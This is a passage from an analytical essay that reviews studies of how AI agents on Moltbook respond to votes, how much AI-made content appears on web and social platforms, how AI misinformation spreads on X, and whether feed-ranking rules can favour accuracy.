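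Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *MoltNet*, reporting that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They followed 148,000 agents for a month and calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted post. The share averaged about 60% for the agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% near the middle of the karma ranking.

Some of that pattern is arithmetic. If an agent writes $n$ posts and the most popular one is equally likely to be any of them, the expected share that comes later is

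$$\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

This gives 33% for three posts, 45% for ten and almost 50% for a hundred. Agents that wrote three or four posts and ignored their votes would therefore produce a figure of about 35%. Only the most popular agents posted more afterwards than chance would predict. That may instead be because Moltbook began waking agents much more often on 5 February, which gave agents whose best post came in the first week more opportunities to post later.

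Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with their personas, the short descriptions of character or interests in their profiles. Among 9,214 agents, average similarity to the persona fell from 0.345 before the most popular post to 0.256 after it, and 71% of agents moved away from their persona. But the comparison doesn't control for time, and the paper also reports that similarity to the persona declines over agents' first seven days whether or not they had a popular post. A craze for minting digital tokens could also have produced much of the drift. More than half of all posts in the dataset were short commands to create tokens, and on 9 February they made up 96% of the day's posts. An agent that wrote a popular post in January and minted tokens in February would appear to have drifted from its persona.

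Both sets of findings can be true, because the studies measured different things. An agent can abandon its persona without writing more like its popular posts, and it can post more without changing what it writes. In terms of the Price equation, Li and colleagues looked for change within agents, while the increase in posting would be a difference in fitness between them. If popular agents post more, their style becomes more common even though no agent has learned anything. But that effect was probably weak on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between karma and total activity, and the agent with the most karma had written four posts.

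*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which agreeable posts rise in the rankings, attract upvotes and push agents further toward seeking approval. The researchers propose this loop in their discussion but did not measure it. They cite MoltNet as evidence for drift. In their own data, from the first 12 days, 66.6% of posts were neutral in tone, 19.5% positive and 13.9% negative. Anger was the main emotion in only 63 of some 230,000 posts. They also found nearly the same mix of tones in very different communities, which suggests that the calm tone came from the models' training rather than the votes.

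### What earned a response

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 84.8% of posts with 500 words or more drew some engagement, compared with 16.6% of those with ten words or fewer. Minting commands, a form of spam, are very short, so long posts may have done better partly because they weren't spam. Length barely correlated with the number of upvotes (0.06). Questions raised the rate of engagement by a factor of 1.8 and emojis by 1.6.

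The author's karma predicted engagement better than anything in the post. This is partly circular, since a post that gets many votes also raises its author's karma. Studies disagree on whether agents with high karma have more followers. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43, while Zerhoudi and colleagues report 0.001.

At least one trait that earned agents more replies, variety in their own posts, became rarer over time, which is the opposite of what we would expect if agents adapted to their audience. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, studied about 30,000 agents that posted on a regular schedule. Agents whose posts differed more from those of other agents got more replies (rank correlation 0.33), as did agents that varied their own posts more. Yet over their first four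 weeks, agents covered a narrower range of subjects each week. The variety of an agent's weekly output fell by 0.013 per week on a scale where identical texts score 0 and unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. In one group tracked for eight weeks, agents averaged 0.49, compared with 0.79 for Reddit users.

The weekly decline is small, and only 65% of agents followed for at least four weeks showed any decline. Replies may also go to distinctive agents mainly because other agents ignore repetitive spam. Even so, the models' own tendencies narrowed the content while the audience, if anything, rewarded variety, as the second view predicts.

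### Why comments and upvotes came apart

On Reddit, posts with ten times as many comments tend to have about ten times as many upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues found that upvotes on Moltbook grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so posts with ten times as many comments tend to have only about six times as many upvotes.

Zerhoudi and colleagues blame the checklist, which included a step for commenting but none for upvoting. A separate reference file encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but they mostly ignored it. Moltbook added an explicit upvoting instruction around 1 March. The share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell slightly. This is weak support for the explanation, although the data cover only four days after the change.

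The missing step may explain why upvotes were scarce, but it can't explain why the exponent is below 1. De Marzo and colleagues point out that if agents were equally reluctant to upvote everything, small and large discussions would both get fewer upvotes, and the exponent would stay at 1. The exponent also remained well below 1 for months after Moltbook changed the checklist. De Marzo and colleagues also ruled out downvotes, votes that stop arriving before comments do, the author's standing, and contentious subjects as causes, but they did not determine what the cause is.

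Repeated commenting might be part of the answer. An agent can comment on a post many times but upvote it only once. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 39.5% of the threads with comments, a single agent other than the thread's author wrote more than half of the comments. De Marzo and colleagues removed the posts that bots had flooded most heavily, but milder repetition could remain.

On Moltbook, some accounts with negative karma drew far more comments than average, apparently because provocative posts triggered many automated replies. A producer that copied the most-discussed posts would therefore learn something different from one that copied the most upvoted.

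### Why approval by agents may not predict approval by people

Comments on Moltbook often barely address the post they answer. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a median wait of 55 seconds for a first comment, and a classifier found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of the message pairs it examined. A person who comments has usually chosen one post over others, while an agent may comment because commenting is on its checklist.

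Agents also rarely express disapproval. Posts received 3.2 million upvotes and only about 19,000 downvotes. The ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content, as judged by an automated classifier, collected 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. People downvote much more often, with downvotes typically making up 10 to 20% of votes on Reddit. A producer that learned from Moltbook's votes would rarely find out that its content was unacceptable.

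Human and AI audiences may also reward different styles. Language models tend to prefer text written by language models, as the experiments on product descriptions showed. Lai and colleagues found that how closely an agent's posts resembled human writing on Reddit made almost no difference to how often other agents replied. People respond to negative headlines and outrage, but both were rare on Moltbook, so its data can't be used to test whether agents would reward them too.

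De Marzo and colleagues did find similarities to human platforms. A few posts attract most of the comments, and new comments tail off over time much as activity does on Twitter. But these patterns concern how attention is distributed, and a feed that favours recent posts could produce them whatever its readers liked. Direct comparisons of agents and people are scarce. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports no known earlier study of AI agents as consumers of recommended content. A better test would be to show the same posts to agents and people and compare their votes.

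### How much people steered the agents

Moltbook always involved humans as well as AI agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by the security firm Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts controlled 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. A security flaw also let outsiders post as any agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, found that nearly all of the 107,000 X accounts linked to agents controlled only one agent each. Both counts could be right, because most registered agents never posted and many of the X accounts looked disposable, with no biography and a default picture.

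Li tried to detect human involvement from the timing of agents' posts. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post will interrupt the pattern. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by the mean gap. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear.

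The second figure is probably too high, because software that works in bursts also posts irregularly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study. Some of these agents acted several times a second, and they attributed the irregular timing to automation. Li supports the method with evidence from a 44-hour shutdown, after which agents needed new access credentials. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that people brought them back. But Li also reports that the share of regular posters rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. Li's explanation for this rise, that scheduled agents returned before people did, contradicts the earlier one.

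The evidence that some accounts were operated in bulk is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in Li's main dataset, almost all of them on 5 February. When several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. After Moltbook intervened, their share fell to 0.5%. The most common comments on that day therefore reflect the output of a few scripts, not the tastes of thousands of independent agents.

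### Operators who keep what works

An agent that ignores its votes can still change if its owner pays attention to them. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners of agents with unusually distinctive posts. Fifty had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds said they made changes at least weekly. One owner noticed that his agent, which wrote about affordable food, was "always responding to the same stuff", and broadened its subject to finance. Later posts follow the revised instructions, so they inherit the change, as selection requires.

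But most of these owners were not selecting mainly for engagement. When asked how they judged their agent, 58.5% chose originality and about 45% chose accuracy and reliability. One owner, who used his agent for promotion, came closer. He told interviewers he didn't much care what it said as long as it earned karma and wasn't flagged as spam. Owners like him may be underrepresented in the survey, because Lai and colleagues contacted only people with distinctive agents, and fewer than a fifth of those people gave usable answers.

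Of the 50 owners who answered a question about reactions from other agents, 34 said the reactions influenced their agent quite a bit or a great deal. Li and colleagues' test detected no such influence from votes. Perhaps the owners themselves responded to the reactions by changing their agents' instructions, or perhaps they overestimated how much their agents learned.

Operators copy what pays them, and engagement shapes their content only to the extent that it pays. In the token-minting craze, the reward was not engagement but tokens, which operators presumably hoped would be worth something. Feng and colleagues counted 356,389 minting posts on 9 February alone. The format spread into communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency, where about a third of the posts that discussed it were complaints.

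Businesses that publish for people have a clearer reason to watch engagement, but small differences are hard to detect. Suppose 2% of viewers click on one format and 2.1% on another, a 5% advantage. A business would need about 315,000 views of each format to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If 3% of viewers clicked on the better format, about 3,800 views of each would be enough.

Small operators can therefore find out which subjects or formats do much better than others, but they will mostly fail to notice the benefit of a slightly more alarming sentence. They may still copy such a sentence by accident, as part of a post that did well for other reasons. A company the size of Meta, which trained its ad-writing model on click data, can detect and reinforce much smaller effects. So the subtle exaggeration that the first view predicts is more likely to spread through large platforms' own tools,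 or through many operators copying one another, than through one operator's tests.

### Which kind of copying is fastest

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found that agents on a public wiki copied what they could see, not what had been successful. On a feed ranked by engagement, however, the visible posts are the successful ones, so agents that copy what they see would select for engagement without checking vote counts.

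Changes to shared instructions can spread even faster. When Moltbook told agents not to post merely because some time had passed, posts per day fell by 48%. When it limited what new agents could do, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, and some rules had less effect than they seemed to. After the largest community banned cryptocurrency promotion, such posts fell by 83%, but their share of that community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because total posting also collapsed. Moltbook's staff did not select these edits by engagement, but an operator could use the same method to give a successful prompt to a thousand accounts at once.

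In the earlier example, a format with a 5% advantage took about 45 rounds to grow from 10% to half of all posts. How long that takes depends on the length of a round, which depends on what gets copied. The last row assumes a new model every three months.

| What carries the change | Length of a round | Time for 45 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Posts or instructions copied at every half-hourly check | 30 minutes | 22.5 hours |
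| Prompts that an owner revises weekly | 1 week | 10 months |
| New versions of a model | 3 months | 11 years |

The real differences are smaller than those in the table, since half an hour is rarely enough to learn which post did better, and a single training run can select much more strongly than 5%. Training also passes on traits whether or not an audience liked them. When Brach and colleagues trained a model on Moltbook posts without regard to votes, its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to as low as 18.7%. Training on the same number of Reddit posts lowered the score to about 21%, so most of the drop was not specific to text written by agents.

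Copying posts and prompts is thus the fastest way for AI producers to adapt, but the best evidence that engagement itself changes later content comes from training, as with Meta's ad model. Agents left to themselves on Moltbook showed no clear sign of learning from votes. That may be due more to their checklist than to their abilities, because the agents in the bidding experiment that reviewed their results and rewrote their own instructions changed after a single revision. Operators can also review results and rewrite instructions by hand. The Moltbook studies show that owners revise their agents often, but not that they keep the prompts that draw the most engagement. To establish that, researchers would need an operator's records of which prompts it tried, how each did with human audiences and which it kept.

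## Which AI-made content reaches large audiences now

Operators rarely publish such records, but anyone can look at what appears in people's feeds. The AI-made videos with the largest known audiences are mostly short spectacles, such as a monkey living like a person, rather than false news or angry politics. This counts against the first forecast. However, researchers have counted some kinds of AI content much more carefully than others and have hardly counted accurate AI content at all.

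### How much AI content there is

Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measured from the feed* that specialised services generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos in 2026. The lower figure, about 17 million a day, is the sum of rates that companies disclosed or the researchers measured. Grok Imagine accounts for more than half of it. These estimates count videos generated, not videos watched, and many may never reach an audience.

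For text, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from a public archive of the web. Detectors make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that contains AI text. If a detector flags a fraction $f$ of all pages, wrongly flags a fraction $e$ of human pages and catches a fraction $c$ of AI pages, the true share is

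$$\theta = \frac{f-e}{c-e}$$

One of the detectors caught about 72.5% of AI text in English. On English-only pages it wrongly flagged 4.5% of human text, so if it flagged 20% of such pages, the true share of AI text would be about 23%. On pages that mixed English with another language it wrongly flagged 28.5% of human text, so if it flagged 30% of those pages, the true share would be about 3%. Visokay and colleagues estimated these false-alarm rates from pages archived before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text. Their full model corrects for the errors of two detectors at once and lets the error rates vary with the type of page.

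Visokay and colleagues found that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship in only 10% of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026. Pew examined only English pages, for which Visokay and colleagues estimate a higher share, 33%. The difference is probably due in part to definitions, since the higher figure includes pages that a model only edited.

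AI text is most common on sites that few people visit. It appeared on 27.5% of pages from the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them, and on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time on the most central group, which holds about 4% of the pages. Weighting pages by the time this random visitor would spend on them would lower the overall share with AI text from 24% to between 16% and 21%. Real readers don't follow links at random, but the direction of the change fits the fourth view's argument that a larger supply need not change what people read.

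Counts from social media come closer to what people see. Kapwing, a video-software company, opened new YouTube and TikTok accounts and classified the first 500 videos each account was shown. It published the YouTube results in its *AI Slop Report* and the TikTok results in *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) covers top search results in Spain, Germany and Poland. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, gathered posts through a browser extension, and The Decoder reports its results.

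| Where and when | Sample | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, new account, May 2026 | First 500 videos | 59% |
| TikTok, tags for children, May 2026 | 2,000 featured videos | 57% |
| TikTok, search, 2025 | Top results in three countries | About 25% |
| Instagram, search, 2025 | Top results in three countries | About 5% |
| YouTube Shorts, new account, October 2025 | First 500 videos | 21% |
| LinkedIn, April–June 2026 | Posts over 250 words | 41% |
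| X, April–June 2026 | Posts over 250 words | 29% |
| Reddit, April–June 2026 | Posts over 250 words | 13% |

These percentages measure different things. Kapwing counted videos with obvious AI visuals and low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voices, so an AI video that looked real would not count. Pangram counted only posts that its detector classified as entirely AI-written. It also counted each post once, as PPC Land explains, so a post seen by thousands of people counted the same as one seen by a single person.

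None of the social media samples is random. Kapwing's TikTok figure comes from one account, and a recommendation system picks later videos partly by how the user responded to earlier ones. A second account might have had a very different feed, so the result is closer to one observation than to 500. The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026) describes a similar New York Times test, in which more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI visuals in one 15-minute session out of several weeks of sessions. Pangram's data come from people who installed an AI detector and agreed to share what they saw, and they may follow unusual accounts. Pangram also profits from concern about AI text, and 404 Media, which covered the data, discloses that Pangram used to advertise with it.

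LinkedIn had the highest share of AI text among the five platforms Pangram covered. It also had the lowest share of misleading posts, about 1%, in Science Feedback's study. The two samples differ in subject and country, but together they suggest that a large share of AI text doesn't by itself lead to many misleading posts. This fits the second forecast better than the first, although Pangram did not measure whether the posts were bland.

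The share of AI slop in Kapwing's TikTok figures also varies widely by subject. Slop made up 35.0% of videos under science and education tags, 33.8% under health and 33.5% under history, but less than 2% under fitness, music and fashion. People presumably want to see a real person when they watch a dance or look at an outfit. Viewers of a science video mostly can't check its claims, and under the third view, producers would therefore spend nothing on accuracy. However, Kapwing did not check how many of the science videos were wrong.

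### What producers make and what people watch

A count of posts can reflect what a few busy accounts share more than what audiences like. According to *Synthetic Politics* (2025), about 12% of images in election posts on X around the 2024 US election were AI-generated, and 10% of the users who shared such images posted 80% of them.

Chowdhury and Chang (2026), in *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition*, collected 2,021 Instagram posts that matched the search terms "anime" and "world cup". The posts had about 490 million views in total, and most of them turned footballers into characters from Japanese animation. All 100 videos that the researchers checked by hand were AI-generated.

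Producers concentrated on a few familiar stars and series. Kylian Mbappé appeared in 305 videos and Lionel Messi in 253, while Bruno Fernandes appeared in three. *Blue Lock*, *Naruto* and *One Piece* made up 60.1% of the anime titles in captions. This uniformity fits the second forecast, but it may have little to do with how models rewrite things, because human fans might have picked the same stars and series.

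The ranking by average views per video differed from the ranking by total views. Videos of Messi had the most total views, but Vozinha and Rayan Cherki, who appeared in far fewer, had some of the highest averages. Among software tools, posts that named the video generator Seedance had the most total views, while the eight that named Fish Audio had the highest average. One hit can dominate an average over eight videos, so these rankings don't prove that producers missed an opportunity.

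After adjusting for follower numbers and other features of the posts, Chowdhury and Chang found that which player appeared made little difference. Viewers may not care much whom they see, or producers may have made so many videos of the most popular players that a video of Mbappé did no better than a video of anyone else, as the models of competition between producers would predict. Only data on how production shifted from week to week could distinguish these explanations.

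Many producers reposted existing material. Of the 1,548 videos Chowdhury and Chang could compare, 772 shared visual material with another video in the collection. Relative to the account's follower count, the second appearance of the same material typically drew 29% as many daily views and 11% as many likes as the first. Third and later appearances drew 14% as many daily views and 4% as many likes. The accounts and dates also differed, so repetition may not be the whole cause. If repetition is the main cause, copying without changes quickly becomes less effective, and a producer who wants the full audience must change something. The model's own tendencies can then shape the content further with each change.

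An experiment at Meta suggests that ordinary AI-heavy accounts don't hold people's attention especially well. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Meta ran on every post with more than 500 views. Meta identified accounts with an excessive number of AI-generated posts, exempted those with high engagement, and showed the rest less often to new users and to a group it calls marginal users. Views among the marginal users rose by 0.21%. The gain is tiny, and because of the exemption, the experiment can't show how people would react to seeing less of the successful accounts. It does suggest that a minority of AI producers have the large audiences.

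### Formats with very large audiences

In October 2025, Kapwing identified which of the top 100 trending YouTube channels in every country published AI slop. The table compares two of the most-watched channels with the World Cup videos and one group of false videos.

| Content | Videos | Total views | Views per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets defeating wild animals (Three Minutes Wisdom, South Korea) | 140 | 2.02 billion | 14 million |
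| A realistic monkey in human situations (Bandar Apna Dost, India) | Over 500 | 2.07 billion | About 4 million |
| Footballers as anime characters | 2,021 | 490 million | 240,000 |
| False claims about the trial of Sean "Diddy" Combs | About 900 | Nearly 70 million | 78,000 |

The last row comes from the news outlet Indicator, which found 26 YouTube channels that mixed AI slop with false claims about the trial. One AI-narrated video, nearly half an hour long, attributed an invented quotation to the rapper Jay-Z and drew 113,000 views. These anonymous channels attracted viewers by inventing dramatic statements by famous people, which makes them the clearest field example of what the first forecast describes.

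The comparison with the animal channels is unfair because Kapwing selected popular channels, while Indicator selected false ones. Still, the gap is wide, and the biggest formats hardly make any factual claims. Imperio de Jesus, with 5.87 million subscribers, shows Jesus in quizzes that he must answer correctly to beat Satan or the Grinch. Cuentos Facinantes, with 5.95 million, makes videos based on the Japanese series *Dragon Ball*. A video of a cat defeating a tiger doesn't need to be accurate, though some viewers may think the footage is real.

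These hits are often repetitive, and many of the monkey videos vary the same situation. Chowdhury and Chang cite ethnographic research on AI-video producers in China, who tested formats and adapted templates that had done well. The resulting content is uniform, as the second view predicts, but it is far from calm or measured and fits the idea of kitsch better.

These channels also support half of the third forecast, because they use gimmicks to win attention. But Kapwing counts only careless, low-quality work as slop, so its figures would leave out a well-made AI film with ten million views and can't show whether quality has risen along with the gimmicks.

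Some formats mix spectacle with factual claims. Kapwing describes a TikTok video in which *Sesame Street* characters miscount cookies. *Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception* (2026) traces a TikTok trend from spring 2025 in which AI-animated scenes showed historical events from the viewpoint of someone present. In January 2026, a coalition of German memorial sites complained that mass-produced AI content trivialises and sensationalises the Holocaust. If sensational scenes of the past draw more viewers than careful ones, falsehoods can spread with them, but nobody has yet compared the two kinds of scene.

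### Misleading posts on X

The most detailed evidence on AI-made falsehoods comes from Community Notes, where X users attach corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025, each with at least one note that raters found helpful. Based on the notes, Google's model Gemma 3 identified 6,024 of the posts as AI-generated. It also classified the posts themselves.

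| Share of misleading posts | AI-generated | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Negative in tone | 60.6% | 72.3% |
| Positive in tone | 12.4% | 10.1% |
| About politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| About health | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| Low believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| Low potential for harm | 38.1% | 27.6% |
| With an image or video | 87.3% | 69.6% |

Most AI-generated posts were still negative. They were negative less often than the other posts mainly because more of them were neutral, not because many were cheerful. Gemma, not readers, rated the posts' believability, and the researchers had told the model that every post was misleading. That may have lowered the ratings for both groups, although human coders who compared pairs of posts mostly agreed with Gemma's ratings.

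After adjusting for the account, the month, the kind of media and the traits in the table, Drolsbach and colleagues found that the AI-generated posts received 15.9% more reposts, 19.3% more likes and 12.3% more impressions (the number of times X displayed them). If producers copied posts in proportion to reposts, a variant with a 15.9% advantage would grow from 10% to half of the total in about 15 rounds of copying.

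Much of this advantage lies in how often people saw the posts. Dividing the repost and like estimates by the impression estimate gives only about 3% more reposts and 6% more likes per impression. But posts that people like and repost also get shown to more people, so views and engagement can't be fully separated. It is also unclear how much AI generation itself matters. Chowdhury and Chang cite a study of Instagram images about the 2024 US election in which meme format predicted engagement more strongly than AI generation did.

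The results for the first forecast are mixed. Negative posts received 26.5% more reposts than neutral ones, which supports the prediction about outrage, but they had 9.7% fewer impressions, and positive posts also received more reposts than neutral ones. Posts with low believability drew more likes and impressions than those with medium or high believability. If engagement depended on fooling people, the more convincing posts should have done better. Many users probably shared the unconvincing ones because they were funny or striking, as in the paradox of virality. Producers who learned from these posts would make their pictures stranger rather than more convincing.

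### How the virality ratio works

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, used a larger set of Community Notes that runs to January 2026. They sorted posts into three types: real images or videos with a misleading caption, edited ones, and AI-generated ones. For each post they added up reposts, likes and replies, and they called a post viral if its total was in the top 1% for that month, with images and videos ranked separately. The virality ratio of a type $c$ in month $m$ is

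$$V(c,m) = \frac{\text{share of } c \text{ among viral posts in } m}{\text{share of } c \text{ among all posts in } m}$$

Suppose that 2,000 posts with images receive notes in one month, that 16% of them are AI-generated, and that the top 1%, or 20 posts, count as viral. If five of the viral posts are AI-generated, the ratio is 25% divided by 16%, or 1.56, which is the average that Chrysidis and colleagues found for AI-generated images. At that ratio, an AI-generated image has about a 1.56% chance of reaching the top 1%. With only 20 viral posts, a sixth AI-generated image would raise the ratio to 1.88. The monthly ratios therefore varied a lot, but they stayed above 1 in most months.

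AI-generated video averaged 1.25. Real media with misleading captions scored 0.91 for images and 0.97 for video. AI images were thus about 1.7 times as likely to go viral as miscaptioned real images, and AI videos were about 1.3 times as likely as miscaptioned real videos.

Miscaptioned media was still more common than AI-generated media, making up 60.2% of the image entries and 75.6% of the video entries, compared with 16.3% and 12.8%. Multiplying these shares by the ratios suggests that around a quarter of viral misleading images were AI-generated and more than half were real pictures with misleading captions. This supports the fourth view, that people who want to mislead never needed AI, though AI's share has been rising.

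AI-generated posts earned relatively more likes, while miscaptioned ones earned relatively more replies and reposts. Which content wins therefore depends on how a platform ranks posts. Giving most weight to likes favours spectacular AI-generated content, while giving most weight to replies favours real footage with a provocative false caption, which would be closer to the first forecast.

### What the counts leave out

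Both studies of X compare false AI posts only with other false posts, so they can't show whether accuracy helps or hurts an AI producer. Detectors estimate whether a model wrote a page, not whether the page is accurate, and counts of slop exclude good work by definition. An accurate AI-written explanation that a million people found useful would probably not appear as a success in any of these studies. This gap affects the fourth forecast most, because nobody records the content that would confirm it. Researchers could fill the gap by applying Science Feedback's method to AI-made posts on every subject.

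The virality of false AI posts may be partly due to how posts come to receive notes. Chrysidis and colleagues found that misleading AI images typically received their first note after 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for miscaptioned images. Perhaps an AI image has to reach more people before somebody questions it. In that case, the AI images that receive notes will be more popular than other posts with notes, even if AI images in general spread no better. View counts on social media often roughly follow a power law, in which the average above any cut-off is proportional to the cut-off. If AI posts needed 12% more views than others to attract a note, that alone would produce the 12% gap in impressions that Drolsbach and colleagues found.

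Convincing fakes are also likely to be missing from the flagged posts. Users can expose even a plausibly captioned photograph by finding the original, but a good AI image has no original to find. If half of all false AI posts were convincing, and users flagged 40% of the unconvincing ones and 10% of the convincing ones, 80% of the flagged posts would be unconvincing. That is close to the 77% that Gemma rated as hard to believe.

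## Whether platform rules can move content toward accuracy

Platforms decide which posts people see, which carry a correction and who gets paid, so they can change what AI producers have reason to copy. But few of their rules depend on whether a post is true. Most act on something easier to detect, such as hostility, repetition or the use of AI, and a producer can often change that without removing the falsehood.

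### How much a platform must catch

In the earlier worked example, rewriting cancelled embellished posts' engagement advantage of $s$ once it toned down more than $s/(1+s)$ of them. The same threshold applies to the fraction $r$ of embellished posts that a platform removes before they earn any engagement. The platform has to remove more than 4.8% of them to cancel an advantage of 5%, and more than 33% to cancel an advantage of 50%.

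Removal usually comes later than that. If a post has already earned a fraction $e$ of its lifetime engagement, removing it takes away only the rest, and the condition becomes

$$r(1-e) > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

If a platform removes embellished posts after they have received 80% of their engagement, it must catch 24% of them to cancel a 5% advantage. It can't cancel a 50% advantage, because even if it caught every embellished post, each would still leave $1.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$ copies for every one that a plain post leaves.

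The platform needs to catch a larger share of embellished posts if it also removes plain ones by mistake. If it wrongly removes 2% of plain posts, the required share rises from 4.8% to 6.7%.

Producers would try to lower $r$ by making embellishments harder to recognise, and to raise $e$ by getting their engagement early, for example by launching a post from many accounts at once. Rivals may also copy a post before the platform takes it down, and the copies stay up. The formula leaves out penalties on the account, which can make a single removal much more damaging to the producer.

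### Asking people what they want to see

A platform can also change its ranking metric, for example by ranking posts according to what users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

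The tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (by 0.24) than the latest tweets did. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they valued its political tweets less (by 0.18).

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each reader from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without this tilt toward the reader's own side.

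Milli and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and people can't ask for accuracy they can't recognise. If a platform ranked by stated preference, AI producers would learn to write whatever people say they want, which might be careful reporting or flattering stories about the reader's own party. Platforms also have a practical reason to keep ranking by engagement, since they record it for every post but seldom know what users would say in a survey. In Twitter's internal tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site.

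### Reordering real feeds

Several research groups have used browser extensions to change people's real feeds without the platforms' help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, had a language model check political posts on X for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence. For some participants, the extension moved any post that expressed at least four of them far down the feed.

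These participants saw 91% fewer hostile posts than a control group. After a week, they rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.5 degrees colder.

Reports differ on the commercial cost of calmer feeds. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in time spent on X or in the rates of liking and resharing. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, which covers the version later published in *Science*, reports that people with calmer feeds spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts. They engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they saw, but total engagement matters more to a company that sells advertising.

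Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) found in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* that hiding toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks reduced both the time people spent there and the number of advertisements they saw.

The largest trial so far, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the effect of re-ranking feeds on the time people spend depends on the platform. It assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, for up to six months around the 2024 election. Pooled across the five rankings, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. X could apparently have made its feeds less divisive and still gained user time. The measurements cover only desktop computers,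 though, and most people use social media on their phones.

The rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, close to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

One of the five rankings favoured reliable content by adding posts from 95 credible news organisations, matched to each user's interests, to make up as much as 15% of the feed. This reduced partisan hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, one of the two largest effects in the trial. But it had no significant effect on how much users knew about the news, and they reported worse experiences on the platforms than the control group did.

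Such a rule would reward accuracy only at the listed outlets. An AI producer that checked its facts would gain nothing until somebody added it to the list, and a listed producer could check less carefully and keep the benefit until somebody removed it.

None of these experiments shows how producers would respond, because the extensions changed what only a few thousand people saw, far too few for a producer to notice. Stray and colleagues expect that creators would write more constructively if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. That may be true of tone, but accuracy might not improve. Two of their rankings favoured posts that an automated classifier judged to show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and an operator could prompt a language model to show all three in posts with invented facts.

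### Penalising tone, haste or a poor record

If falsehood spreads because it tends to be emotional, a platform might reduce it by recommending calmer posts. Pagan, Philippou and De Pasquale (2025), in *Learning to Control Misinformation*, simulated a recommender that does this. Users have an average emotional intensity $\bar{x}$ between 0 and 1, and a recommender that maximises engagement alone matches it. With a penalty of strength $\rho$, the simpler version of their recommender instead aims for content with intensity

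$$u = \frac{\bar{x}}{1+\rho}$$

At $\rho = 2.5$, the recommender selects content less than a third as intense as its users. Pagan and colleagues drew the content from 4,000 fact-checked statements, half of them false. A language model scored the emotional intensity of the false statements at 0.537 on average and the true ones at 0.379. The penalty reduced the share of false statements in the recommendations by up to 76%.

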